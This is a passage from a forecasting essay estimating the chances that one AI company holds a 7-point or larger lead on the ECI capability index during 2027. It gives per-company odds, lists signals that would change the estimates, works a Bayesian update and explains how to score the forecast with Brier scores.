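Suppose that firms keep their best models in-house often enough to hide one in three of the large leads that AI-led research creates. The second part of the formula, q × p₁, then falls from 7.5% to 5% for *public* gaps, and the total falls from 12% to about 9%. 12% remains the better estimate of the chance that a large lead exists, whether or not it is public.

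Pauses can create a lead, but usually only if more than one firm stops. A rival level with the leader falls 7 points behind only if it releases nothing better for about six months, and the leader is well ahead only if every rival is at least 7 points behind. OpenAI's safety pauses this autumn probably contributed to the apparent 8-point gap in November, but it closed within eight days. If each of the leader's two nearest rivals has a 15% chance of being in a long delay at any time, both are delayed about 2% of the time. Perhaps half of those cases would produce a 7-point gap, which adds 1 percentage point to the estimate.

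A pause that stopped every firm at once would not change the gap between them, but restrictions on a single firm could. The dispute over Fable 5 took one firm's model offline, and a government that kept such a model offline for months could determine which firm leads.

Together, the adjustments bring the estimated chance of a gap on 31 December to 10%. Their effects on the chance of a gap at some point in the year roughly cancel out, so that estimate stays at 43%.

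### The estimates

| Event in 2027 | Estimate | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| One firm is at least 7 points ahead on 31 December | 10% | 5–20% |
| One firm is at least 7 points ahead at some time | 43% | 25–65% |
| One firm stays at least 7 points ahead for six months running | 3% | 1–8% |
| One firm gets so far ahead that rivals cannot recover | 1% | Under 1% to 3% |

The top of the first range corresponds to q = 30% and p₁ = 75%. The bottom allows for the chance that the simulation's lower figure for an ordinary year is more accurate than the count.

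A stricter bar would lower all but the last of these. If the frontier gains 21 points in 2027, a true six-month lead is 10.5 points, and no firm has had a public lead that large since OpenAI with GPT-4 in 2023. Cutting p₀ to between 1% and 2% for that reason lowers the estimate for 31 December to about 7%.

Combining three forecasts seems the best way to estimate who leads the ECI. The record since September 2024 gives OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 12% and Google 5%. The record since June gives Anthropic 58% and OpenAI 42%. A forecast based only on resources and current standing might give each of the three 28% and everyone else 16%. Giving the last forecast half the weight and the others a quarter each puts OpenAI at 45%, Anthropic at 32%, Google at 15% and the rest at 8%. The table's figures are three points lower for OpenAI and three points higher for Anthropic, because Anthropic may be improving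 faster and OpenAI has recently had longer safety pauses.

| Company | Top ECI score on 31 December 2027 | At least 7 points ahead that day | First on Arena that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 42% (30–55%) | 4% | 13% (5–25%) |
| Anthropic | 35% (25–50%) | 3.5% | 33% (20–45%) |
| Google | 15% (8–25%) | 1.5% | 42% (30–55%) |
| All others | 8% (3–15%) | 1% | 12% (5–20%) |

The third column divides the 10% in proportion to each company's chance of leading. xAI and Meta account for most of the 8% for other companies. Chinese developers together get about 1%, since Epoch AI found that their models trailed American ones by at least four months throughout 2023–2025.

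Google's figure for Arena lies between the 37% and 51% from the earlier calculation. OpenAI's is low because of its record there, but not close to zero, since one new model could change voters' habits within weeks. Betting prices last March also implied that first place on Arena loses most of its predictive value within a few months.

### What should change the estimates

The most useful number to watch is Gemini 4's ECI score. If Gemini 4 Carbon or Neon scores above 170, Google's chance of leading should be 20% or more. If neither reaches 166, 10% is high enough. The ECI table should also show whether November's 8-point gap was real. If it was, the chance of another in 2027 rises to about 60%.

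Some other developments have clear consequences:

- A company introduces a training method that its rivals don't have, as OpenAI did in September 2024. This mostly raises the chance of a large gap at some time in the year, because rivals copied the last such method within about four months.
- OpenAI releases the base model that it disclosed in November and the finished product scores 181 or more while rivals stay at 174. The "at some time" event has then happened, and the estimate for 31 December should rise by a few points only, unless several months pass without a reply.
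- A leading company goes more than three months without a better public model. Its chance of leading should fall by perhaps a third if the cause is a failed training run, and by less if it has a finished model that it could release.
- Two or more developers publish research speed-ups measured in the same way. If one firm's is at least half as large again as its nearest rival's, q should roughly double.

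Bayes' rule turns an observation about the gap itself into a new value of q. Suppose that by 1 July 2027 one firm has been at least 5 points ahead for three months running. Nothing like this has happened since the first reasoning models, so give it a 4% chance in an ordinary year and a 40% chance in a year of widening gaps. (Both are judgements.) Then

new q = (0.15 × 0.40) ÷ (0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.04) = 64%

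and the two-regime formula gives 34% for 31 December. If July arrives without such a lead, q falls to 10%. By then a firm also has less time to pull away, so p₁ should fall too, to perhaps 20%, and the formula gives between 6% and 7%.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecaster should save the estimates before 1 January 2027 and score them against Epoch's table as of 31 January 2028, counting only models released by 31 December 2027. The delay gives Epoch time to test December's releases. The forecaster should also save a copy of that table, because a later version might change whether a gap meets the threshold.

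If the measured gap is exactly 7 points, there is only about a 50% chance that the real gap is at least 7. If each score has a 90% interval of 3 points either way and the errors are independent, the measured gap has to be about 10 points before that chance reaches 90%. The new method Barry describes compares models directly, so it may give a better estimate of this chance. The event should still be settled by the central scores, with the probability reported next to the result.

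Readers can check the first three events using only the table and a calendar. The fourth can't be settled at the end of 2027, but a usable substitute is whether any other firm matches the leader's 31 December 2027 score by the end of 2028.

The Brier score for the 10% forecast is 0.01 if there is no 7-point gap on 31 December and 0.81 if there is one. A 5% forecast would score 0.0025 or 0.90. If the right probability is 10%, it would take nearly 400 independent questions like this to show with reasonable confidence that 10% was the better forecast, so we can't tell which is better from one year's result.

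The forecast of the leader is easier to judge. The squared errors for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and "all others" add up to 0.49 if OpenAI leads, 0.63 if Anthropic does, 1.03 if Google does and 1.17 if anybody else does (lower is better). Giving each of the four 25% would score 0.75 whoever leads, so the estimates in the table do better than equal odds only if OpenAI or Anthropic leads.
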